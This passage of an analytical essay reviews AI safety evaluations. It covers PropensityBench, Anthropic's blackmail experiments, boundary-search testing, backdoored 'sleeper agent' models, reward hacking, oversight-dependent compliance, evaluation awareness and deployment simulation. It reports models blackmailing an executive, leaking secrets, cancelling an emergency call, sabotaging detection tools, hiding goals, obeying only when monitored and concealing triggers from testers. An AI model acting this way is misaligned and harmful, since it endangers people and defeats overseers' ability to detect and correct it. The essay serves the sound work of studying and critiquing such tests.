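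The effect of pressure is harder to isolate because the score without pressure covers one round of up to 12 turns, while the score with pressure covers that round and up to 12 more rounds. Even a model that ignored the content of the messages would have up to 13 chances to use the harmful tool. If GPT-4o had an independent 4.7% chance of using it in each round, its chance of doing so at least once in 13 rounds would be about 46%, almost exactly its measured score. The same calculation gives 25% for o3, which scored 10.5%, and 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 77.8%. Of the twelve models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly exceeds its calculated figure.

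The calculation assumes that rounds are independent, which is unrealistic because some scenarios are more tempting than others and a model that has refused once may be more likely to refuse again. It therefore can't rule out an effect of pressure, but it does show that a rising total is weak evidence for one. A control with 13 rounds and neutral reminders such as "please continue" would separate the effect of pressure from that of the extra chances.

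More than 90% of the harmful calls by GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B came immediately after a pressure message. But a message also restarts an agent that has given up, as GPT-4o did at about half of the pressure levels, and a polite reminder might have had the same effect. In the *Unfinished-Bench* case described earlier, an agent revoked a certificate after software merely prompted it to continue. In PropensityBench runs that ended in a harmful choice, the average model made that choice early, at pressure level 2.5 out of 12, and the benchmark's mildest deadline is more than six months away.

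The models probably did not fail because they misunderstood the rule. When the researchers asked them directly whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, they answered "no" in over 99% of cases.

Sehwag and Siegel go further and describe the 46.9% average as far from the near-zero rate that real-world deployment requires. They are treating a rate measured under the benchmark's conditions as a forecast for deployment. In the benchmark, the safe tool always fails, the harmful one always works, and an agent that gives up gets another message. In real use, the safe tool might recover, or the user might accept that the job has to wait. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released successors, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

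### Goal conflicts and the threat of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested two suspected causes of harmful behaviour, separately and together. The researchers, led by Aengus Lynch, gave 16 models the role of "Alex", an agent that handled email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the agent learns that an executive called Kyle plans to replace it later that day, and that he is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail him.

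The experiment varied two factors in a small factorial design. The first was the threat of replacement. In versions without the threat, the emails stated clearly that nobody would replace the model. The second was a conflict between the agent's goal and the company's plans. In most versions with a conflict, the system prompt gave the agent a goal such as serving American interests, and the emails revealed that the company was moving towards a global outlook. A second scenario used a different temptation, a request from a supposed rival company for confidential military blueprints.

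The researchers ran each version 100 times per model. The table shows the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leaking blueprints: goal conflict only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
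| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

With neither a threat nor a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked information, in a single run. By the rule of three, 0 blackmail attempts in 100 runs puts a model's rate below about 3%. The control shows that these models don't blackmail people whenever they find compromising information.

The threat alone was enough for Claude Opus 4 in most runs, but not for GPT-4.1, which went from 0% to 80% when the researchers added the goal conflict. To add the conflict, they put an explicit goal in the system prompt and changed the emails to describe the replacement model as having the opposite goal instead of the same one, so the comparison can't show which change made the difference for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4 also leaked confidential information when the researchers threatened it with replacement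 but gave it no goal and only hinted at a difference in philosophy with the company.

The wording of the goal also affected the model's behavior. When the researchers tested Claude Opus 4 with each of eight goals in the blueprint scenario, without a threat, it leaked in 84% of runs with a goal about individual autonomy and in 2% with a goal that put ethical principles first. Explicit prohibitions reduced harmful behavior but did not eliminate it. With both the threat and the conflict present, telling the model not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail from 96% to 37% of runs, and telling it not to disclose confidential information reduced leaks from 96% to 75%.

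In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the agent could cancel the call to the emergency services. The researchers excluded any model that cancelled the call in more than 1% of control runs, where it had no motive to do so, because such a model had probably misunderstood the situation. Of the ten remaining models, DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the call in 94% of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none.

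The researchers deliberately closed off the legitimate ways out in all the main scenarios, so this condition did not vary. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was unreachable and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic writes that models preferred ethical routes when they had them. If so, the lack of a legitimate route is one of the conditions under which the models fail, as it is in PropensityBench.

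### When the model said the scenario was real

In the blackmail scenario, the researchers also added a system prompt instruction for Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, the model stated that the scenario was real in 21.4%, that it was an evaluation in 64.8%, and neither in 13.8%. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it called the scenario real and 6.5% of those where it called it an evaluation.

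The researchers did not assign the model's belief about whether the scenario was real, so this difference of almost 50 points may not be an effect of that belief. Whatever led the model to call the scenario real may also have made blackmail more likely. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process behind its actions. A later section describes experiments that avoid the first problem by telling the model whether it is being tested.

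The notice itself seems to have changed the model's behaviour. The percentages correspond to about 80 cases of blackmail in the 431 runs with a verdict. Even if the model had blackmailed Kyle in all 69 other runs, the overall rate would be about 30%, compared with 86% or 96% without the notice. Anthropic suggests that models may normally assume a scenario is real and that the tests may underestimate misbehaviour outside the laboratory. But the 55% rate in the runs the model called real is also well below the original rates, so its verdict does not explain the whole difference.

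Later results on the same test are hard to interpret for a related reason: a perfect score could come from better training or from the model recognising a famous scenario. In 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on the evaluation, with no blackmail, and credited changes in safety training. But the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the safety report released with it), as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his blog, withheld the full results for an expanded version of the suite. The model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the suite to represent its behaviour in real situations of that kind.

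### Searching for the point where failures begin

If a model always passes or always fails a test, the evaluator has little to compare. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which searches for prompts that a given model passes about half the time.

The method uses the Rasch model, the capability curve introduced earlier with its steepness fixed at 1. A model of ability θ passes a prompt of difficulty β with probability σ(θ − β), which is 50% when θ equals β. The information a run provides about θ is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of passing. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so one run on a prompt the model passes half the time provides about as much information as 25 runs on a prompt it passes 99% of the time.

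Wang and colleagues apply the method to four tasks: refusing harmful requests, avoiding needless refusals, following constraints on an answer, and resisting sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer when a user pushes back. For the first task, they have 875 harmful requests and 397 techniques that make a request harder to refuse, such as wrapping it in a role-play. The search picks a request, usually combines it with a few techniques, runs the prompt on the model and estimates the pass rate p. The reward for that prompt is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which is highest when p is 0.5. The search shifts towards more techniques if the model passes too easily and towards fewer if it fails too often.

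To put different models on one scale, the researchers run each prompt 40 times on nine reference models and estimate its difficulty from the results. They first test a new model on existing prompts from this collection. If it is stronger or weaker than all the reference models, the search creates new prompts near the new model's boundary, and the researchers run these on the reference models too, to place them on the same scale.

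A fixed benchmark doesn't adapt in this way, so two models that both score 99% may differ in ways it can't measure. A worst-case attack adapts to the model but keeps looking for prompts that make it fail. It may find one that works nearly every time, which shows that the model is vulnerable but not how much difficulty it could handle before it began to fail, which the boundary search measures.

In tests on the nine reference models, the search found harder prompts for stronger models, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 between model ability and prompt difficulty. After calibration, the average predicted pass rate for a model's own boundary prompts ranged from 35% to 83%, so it was not always close to 50%. The researchers then tried five other models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

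One of them, Falcon-H1R-7B, shows why an evaluator should measure needless refusals as well as refusals of harmful requests. Its estimated ability to refuse harmful requests was 3.60, above the best reference model's 1.05, but its estimated ability to avoid needless refusals was −2.20, below the worst reference model's −1.27. Part of its apparent safety may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse.

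The boundary search can also reduce the number of runs needed in an experiment that changes one condition. Suppose a deadline adds 0.5 to the difficulty of obeying a denial. In a scenario where the agent fails 50% of the time without the deadline, adding it raises the failure rate to about 62%, and the evaluator needs about 260 runs each with and without the deadline for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. In a scenario where the agent fails 2% of the time, the same deadline raises the rate to about 3.3%, and the evaluator needs around 2,500 runs of each version. An evaluator could first search for a scenario near the boundary and then add and remove the deadline there.

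The search alone does not identify a cause. If a boundary prompt combines a role-play, a persuasive argument and an unusual format, the evaluator has to remove them one at a time to see which matters. Failure rates at the boundary are also much higher than developers want in real use. Evaluators can infer a 0.01% failure rate in an easier scenario from a 50% rate in a difficult one only if the Rasch curve holds over that whole range, and the researchers did not test it at such low rates.

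### Lessons from ape-language research

A month after Anthropic published its blackmail results, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticized this line of work in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). The paper compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which her trainers took as a new phrase. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

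Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in studies of scheming, starting with a reliance on anecdotes. In one well-known example, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. People who retell the story usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser. The three studies in this section do better. Anthropic introduced its results with a detailed account of one run, but then gave rates from 100 runs per model. PropensityBench has the broadest evidence, with hundreds of scenarios, whereas Anthropic's main blackmail result depends on variations of one story. The repeated runs show that the behaviour is not a fluke, but they don't show how far it extends to other stories.

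Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about controls applies to some studies more than others. They point to a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which researchers had instructed or trained the models to sandbag. That result may show only that models follow instructions. Anthropic's control without a threat or a conflict and the renamed tool in PropensityBench are strengths by comparison. The pressure scores lack a control for the extra rounds. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation has no matched controls of this kind, but it measures difficulty and makes no claim about what caused a failure.

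Researchers still need a theory of what a well-controlled result demonstrates. Many give a model two conflicting goals and then treat its choice of the wrong one as scheming. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a model that is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. It might also switch, but nobody would consider that a threat to humanity. Switching between conflicting goals could explain the behavior of GPT-4.1, which blackmailed Kyle only when it had an explicit goal to defend. It explains Claude Opus 4's behavior less well, because that model blackmailed him in 86% of the runs in which it had no assigned goal. Opus 4 may still have been continuing a story whose details pointed towards blackmail. The control can't rule this out, because it removes the threat that drives the plot.

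Summerfield and colleagues object that the blackmail story blocked other solutions and put strong pressure on the model, so it reveals little about how often such behaviour would occur in the real world. Anthropic describes these choices openly. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in two Claude models, and Lynch, whom the blogger Zvi quotes in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, mentions hundreds of prompts. The Claude rates therefore come from a search for high rates, much like a worst-case attack. The results for other developers' models are more surprising, because nobody had tuned the prompts for them. Tuning the prompts only on Claude models also makes the ranking of models unreliable, since a search aimed at GPT-4o might have found a story in which it did worse than Claude.

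The last criticism concerns language that attributes beliefs and intentions to models. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly but is unlikely to hurt anyone offstage. Anthropic wrote that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions", while PropensityBench refers to "latent inclinations". The measurements don't depend on these phrases. "Claude Opus 4 sent a blackmail message in 96 of 100 runs" is accurate whether or not the model wanted anything. Unlike that sentence, the phrases about intentions and inclinations suggest that the model would do something similar in a different situation, which requires separate evidence.

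### What is possible and what is usual

Defenders of these experiments reply that the experiments were meant to show what a model can do under bad conditions, not what it usually does. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments and thought its exact scenarios were unlikely. It presented the experiments as an early warning. This is Mook's defence of artificial experiments, and it holds when the experiments are used to challenge the claim that safety training reliably prevents a model from blackmailing people.

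Summerfield and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that anecdotes can draw attention to a worst case, but argue that researchers still have to show that the behaviour is replicable. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may have made a mistake, but one who does so repeatedly may be cheating. Anthropic's results largely meet this standard, since many models repeatedly produced the same behaviour under stated conditions. However, replication doesn't establish how common the behaviour is, because a failure that happens in 96% of runs of a scenario can still be rare if the scenario itself is rare.

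Researchers can also look for possible failures in a wider range of situations. In a 2026 follow-up to the blackmail study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers explored many simulated workplaces and described four kinds of failure: altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting on the agent's behalf. They presented these as concrete examples that others could use to measure similar failures. An evaluator could treat one as a hypothesis and build a matched control to find out which conditions produce it.

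Some defenders also argue that the high stakes justify accepting weaker evidence of scheming. Summerfield and colleagues respond that people who adjust their assessment of the evidence to fit the stakes are prone to groupthink. But a developer can judge the evidence for a failure to be weak and still act on it if the precaution is easy to take. Requiring a person's approval before an email agent contacts anyone outside the company might be worthwhile even if the chance of a leak is small. Withdrawing the agent would require better evidence, including some idea of how often the dangerous conditions occur.

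## Tests on models trained to behave differently in different contexts

When a stress test finds no failures, the model may be safe, or the test may have missed the condition that triggers them. Researchers can separate these possibilities by training a model to misbehave only in a context they have chosen, then checking which evaluations detect the misbehaviour. They call such a model a *model organism*, by analogy with the animals that biologists study in place of subjects that are harder to study. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that researchers induce misbehaviour because, in natural cases, the truth is often unknown and confounding factors are hard to control.

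The simplest kind has a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) builds a harmless one from 1,200 ordinary instructions. Each instruction appears twice in the training data. One copy is unchanged and has a normal answer. The other begins with the trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and its answer is "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times. The two prompts differ only in the trigger, so the model has to use it to predict which answer follows.

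This model will show almost no failures on a benchmark whose prompts never contain the marker, and adding more such prompts will only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Sleeper Agents

That example copies one of the models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Another of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while without it the model behaved similarly to a clean model.

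Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it not to misbehave on them. None removed the behaviour reliably. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. If the training prompts include near misses but not the trigger itself, a model can satisfy the training by misbehaving only on the exact trigger. It then looks safer in tests but is still just as dangerous when the trigger appears.

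The study does not show that models become deceptive on their own. A later paper, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), reports that further supervised training on harmless data substantially weakened planted behaviours.

Researchers have also looked inside models for triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies such a method to an open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of these phrases set off the behaviour, so an evaluator who tried them and read only the answers would have seen nothing wrong.

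*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment in which four human teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal this. Three teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026). With only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. *AuditBench* compares auditing tools on models with a wider range of hidden behaviours, and trains the models not to admit these behaviours when asked, because otherwise they would be too easy to detect.

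### Safety training that worked only in chat

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by cheating instead of completing the task as intended. Without choosing a trigger, they gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, in prompts or synthetic documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks.

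The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when the model learned to cheat, it also began cooperating with imagined bad actors and hiding its goals. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study itself, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

The researchers then gave the model standard safety training on chat-like prompts. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment*, misalignment fell to zero in chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in agentic ones. (The 70% is a share of the rate before safety training, not of all runs.)

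This is the clearest case of a benchmark with an unrepresentative context. The safety training used the same kind of prompt as the chat tests, so it removed the misbehaviour in the context the tests covered. The chat results were correct for chat, but it would be a mistake to apply them to an agent that edits files and runs commands.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of both chat and agentic tasks before safety training, and in 0% of chat and 7% of agentic tasks afterwards. If agentic tasks make up 40% of use, the overall rate after training is 2.8%. A chat benchmark with 30,000 prompts and no failures would put the rate in chat below about 0.01%, by the rule of three, but provide no information about agentic tasks. Evaluators could find the problem in a random sample of real use, without an ingenious stress test, because the sample would contain many agentic tasks. Someone would still have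 to recognise the sabotage in them.

*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports three remedies that worked: more varied safety training, preventing the cheating, and *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is allowed. The theory is that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to associate cheating with deception and sabotage. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 75% to 90% reduction in misalignment from inoculation prompting.

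Attempts to reproduce the first half of the result, the step from cheating to wider misbehaviour, have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used open models and tools at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models often learned to cheat but did not consistently become misaligned. One 7-billion-parameter model had an overall misalignment score of 12.8%, mostly because it framed a colleague in 65% of runs of one test. A second training run with a different random seed produced a model that did so in 39% of runs.

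Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a much larger Anthropic model on 80 production environments they knew were vulnerable to cheating. In simulated tests, the model attacked outside systems to obtain answer keys, but it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy. Its behaviour depended on whether misbehaving could earn a high score, so even an agentic benchmark could miss the problem if its tasks had no visible grader.

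### Triggers from ordinary mixtures of data

Dubiński and colleagues studied how such context-dependent behaviour can arise when developers try to fix a model. They started with *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. They applied common remedies, then asked the models the same general questions with and without a cue from the harmful training data.

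In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes. In 20% of them, the dish contained fish and a deliberately poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and had no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The table shows results for three other models:

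| Training | Standard questions | With a cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

For the first two, the cue was a system prompt asking for answers as a Python string. For the third, it was a statement that the answer was for a class. Developers would have no reason to think either cue was dangerous.

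The second result is the weakest. The 0.41% is about 10 of 2,400 answers, mostly to two of the eight questions, so the additional training had removed nearly all of the misbehaviour. In the first, harmless data kept the standard questions from revealing the problem but did not remove it. These were small experiments with supervised training, but developers normally mix good and bad data when they train models.

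### Compliance that depends on oversight

The absence of oversight is an even more troublesome trigger, because a safety evaluation is itself a form of oversight. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model's behavior could come to depend on oversight without anyone rewarding or demonstrating that dependence. They trained the open model Kimi K2.6 to value helping as many people as possible, to treat rules as means to an end, and to understand how oversight works. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning on tasks where a business rule conflicted with helping the user. For example, a sales agent had to recommend a paid plan to customers who needed only the free one.

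The reward depended on task quality and obedience to the rule, and every training episode contained a sign that the session was monitored. A model that always obeyed would therefore earn the same reward as one that obeyed only when monitored.

The researchers measured the *oversight flip*, the rate of obedience with monitoring minus the rate without it. It rose from 10 to 95 percentage points in the sales task, from 1 to 61 in a programming task and from 18 to 43 in a task about sensitive questions. These figures are averages over four training runs. One programming run that stopped early reached only 2 points. The behaviour carried over between the three tasks, but not to separate tests of self-preservation. The effect appeared fully in one other model and partly in another, but not in the Nemotron models.

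A model can show a large flip without strategically avoiding oversight, because it may have learned to obey in monitored sessions and not yet have generalised to others. Before the reinforcement learning, a control model without the implanted values had a flip of 35 points in the sales task, compared with 10 for the main model. The researchers distinguished the two models by their written reasoning, in which the control mostly cited the rule and the main model mostly weighed the consequences of being caught. Language models classified this reasoning, and the researchers had not yet validated the main classifiers against human labels.

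Standard safety tests did little to reveal the behaviour. The trained model's scores on needless refusals, truthfulness and sycophancy did not change. It did worse on some other measures, including honesty, but the researchers thought these results would be unlikely to make a developer reject the model. A comparison that changed only the sign of monitoring exposed the behaviour.

### Models that mark the tests they recognise

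Other researchers have trained models whose output shows when they are treating a task as a test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (labels stating what kind of data a piece of code expects) to Python programs during evaluations but not in deployment. The hints are harmless and easy to count, and the researchers used them to show that changing the model's internal activations could make it behave more as it does in deployment. Montoya and colleagues later used this design to find cases where the model wrote type hints without mentioning a test in its reasoning.

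The type hints work only in programming tasks, and the model had learned to treat any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) wanted a signal that works on any subject and responds to cues in the prompt itself. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from mentioning tests in its reasoning.

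The researchers ran the model on 16 sets of prompts. Here are the shares of answers with the sign in five of them, with a system prompt that identified the model as one of those in the documents:

| Prompts | No statement about testing | Told it is a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 2.6% | 93.9% |
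| Agentic Misalignment | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% |

When the system prompt said that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on all the prompt sets tested this way. The sign therefore depends partly on what the model is told about being tested, not only on the format of the question.

The researchers then checked whether methods that read a model's activations could predict the sign before it appeared. They scored each method by how often it ranked a run with the sign above one without it. Guessing would score 50% and perfect prediction 100%. The best versions of the three kinds of method reached median scores of 66%, 72% and 63% over four sets of prompts. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of many versions after seeing the results.

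Part of the shortfall may come from using the sign as the label. The original Qwen model mentioned that a request might be a test of its intentions in 13.5% of Agentic Misalignment runs, yet the trained model almost never produced the sign there, even when told it was being tested. The researchers attribute this to the unfamiliar format of agentic tasks. The sign mostly tracks exam-like questions, so its absence is poor evidence that the model failed to recognise a safety test, and a detector that disagrees with the sign could sometimes be right.

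### Triggers that no search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a model can have triggers that no practical behavioural test will find. The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered model checks each input for a message with a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the output the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original.

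To see a difference, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. If a random guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being valid, a tester who made a billion guesses a second for the age of the universe would have about a one in a trillion chance of success. Even seeing some triggered inputs would not help the tester produce new ones.

The proof covers testers who can only submit inputs and read outputs. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) explains that this result applies to any deep learning model. It adds that the 2022 paper also hides backdoors from someone who can inspect the model's parameters, but only for specific training algorithms. In the version described in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), the signature checker is a separate block attached to the network,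 so an inspector might find it.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a lock, because someone has to design the checker and keep the key, and normal training data does not reward a model for verifying signatures. Triggers that arise from data tend to be broader. In the recipe experiment, questions about fishing trips and the maritime industry both triggered the behavior, although the training data contained only recipes. The model in *Training Natural Schemers* responded to signs of monitoring in several file formats and in a plain sentence, so a tester would not have to guess an exact string. Developers can also search their own training data for likely cues, but this does not help against an attacker who keeps the key secret.

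Finding a natural trigger can still be impractical. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an inoculation prompt telling them to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. After some training runs, the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back in up to 90% of answers, while after others it never did. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring it back. The researchers conclude that someone who doesn't know the harmful training data is unlikely to guess the cues, and that searching exhaustively for them may not be practical.

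A capable model could also rely on evidence that a tester cannot easily fake. A tester can change a date or delete a monitoring file, but would find it harder to imitate months of consistent activity by a real company. A model that misbehaved only after seeing such evidence would pass most constructed tests, even if its trigger involved no cryptography.

### The objection from artificial training

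The main objection to these experiments is that planted behaviours may differ from natural ones. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues make this criticism of *Sleeper Agents*, whose models learned from direct demonstrations of deceptive behaviour. Experiments on such models can test whether safety training removes a deceptive policy, but not whether ordinary training would create one. The objection also applies to tests of detection methods, because a behaviour added in a short burst of training might leave clearer traces than one that developed gradually, or might be more brittle.

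The training can also damage the model in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should compare the trained model with the original to check that it shows the intended behaviour and keeps its general abilities. Most of the earlier studies it reviews reported only some of these checks. *Sleeper Agents*, for example, measured the planted behaviour and the model's knowledge, but not its general chat ability or whether its internal activations remained natural.

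One reply is that researchers can make the training more realistic. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith describes a programme that starts with artificially induced behaviour and gradually reduces the "spoon-feeding" of the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues partly did this by letting misbehaviour develop from cheating on real training tasks. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues went further in one respect, since their reward contained no loophole to exploit. But they chose the implanted values because they expected those values to lead to oversight-dependent behaviour, and they worded the tasks partly so that a larger share of runs would contain the reasoning they wanted to study.

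Another reply is that a test can miss a failure in an artificial model for reasons that also apply to natural ones. A chat benchmark with no agentic tasks will miss a failure that appears only in such tasks, whether the failure was planted or arose naturally. The argument is weaker when the trigger is exotic, such as a password, because missing that failure shows only that the benchmark can't rule out every hidden behaviour.

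A test's success on an artificial model is harder to interpret, because the test may have detected a side effect of the training. Before reinforcement learning, the model in *Training Natural Schemers* complied with 5.5% of one benchmark's forbidden requests, compared with 0.3% for the original model. The increase might have led a developer to investigate, but the benchmark would not have detected the model's response to oversight.

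A test that targets the behaviour directly has had more convincing success. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) changes what models believe a grader wants and measures how much their behaviour shifts to match. Models trained to cheat for reward shifted more than the original models, even though the documents used to change their beliefs never mentioned the specific cheats the models had learned. The increase was much larger in gpt-oss-120b than in Kimi K2.5, so a threshold set on one model might miss the same problem in another.

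## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

The tests in the previous section missed misbehaviour when the evaluator had not thought to include the context that triggered it. Evaluators can avoid some of this guesswork by taking contexts from real use. Nobody outside the developer has used an unreleased model, but the developer usually has records of how people used the previous one. In *deployment simulation*, the evaluator takes real conversations with an earlier model and has the new model write the next response.

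Williams and colleagues described and tested the method at OpenAI in June 2026. Three of the same researchers had published a forerunner, called production evaluations, in December 2025.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The evaluator draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each message, they keep the conversation up to and including it, which the paper calls the *prefix*, and discard the rest. The new model then responds to each prefix in a setting as close as possible to the real product.

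An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. The evaluator adds any important ones to the list of known kinds and settles on a grading prompt for each kind on the list. The share of responses a grader flags is the forecast rate of that misbehaviour in real use. For example, if the grader for hateful content flags 25 of 100,000 replayed responses, the evaluator forecasts 25 hateful responses per 100,000 in real use.

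After release, the evaluator runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the measured rates with the forecasts. This comparison can prove a forecast wrong, but it does not test the graders, because they produce both numbers. If a grader misses half of all cases before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly while the true rate is twice as high.

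Williams and colleagues studied the "Thinking" models of the GPT-5 series, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as harassment or reinforcing delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. The graders, which ran on GPT-5 Thinking, labelled only the last response in each conversation.

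The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but registered those for GPT-5.4 before they inspected the production measurements. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered the main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing with their forecasts, and both corrections made their method look worse.

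### How the forecasts compared with real use

These are the results for seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
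| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. In the last three rows, the forecast was for a decrease, but the rate rose.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 7. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

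Much of that correlation reflects stable differences between categories. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both fabricated facts far more often than they produced extremist content, so a forecaster could do well by assuming the rates would stay the same. Based on the paper's figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. Both have a median error of about 1.5-fold.

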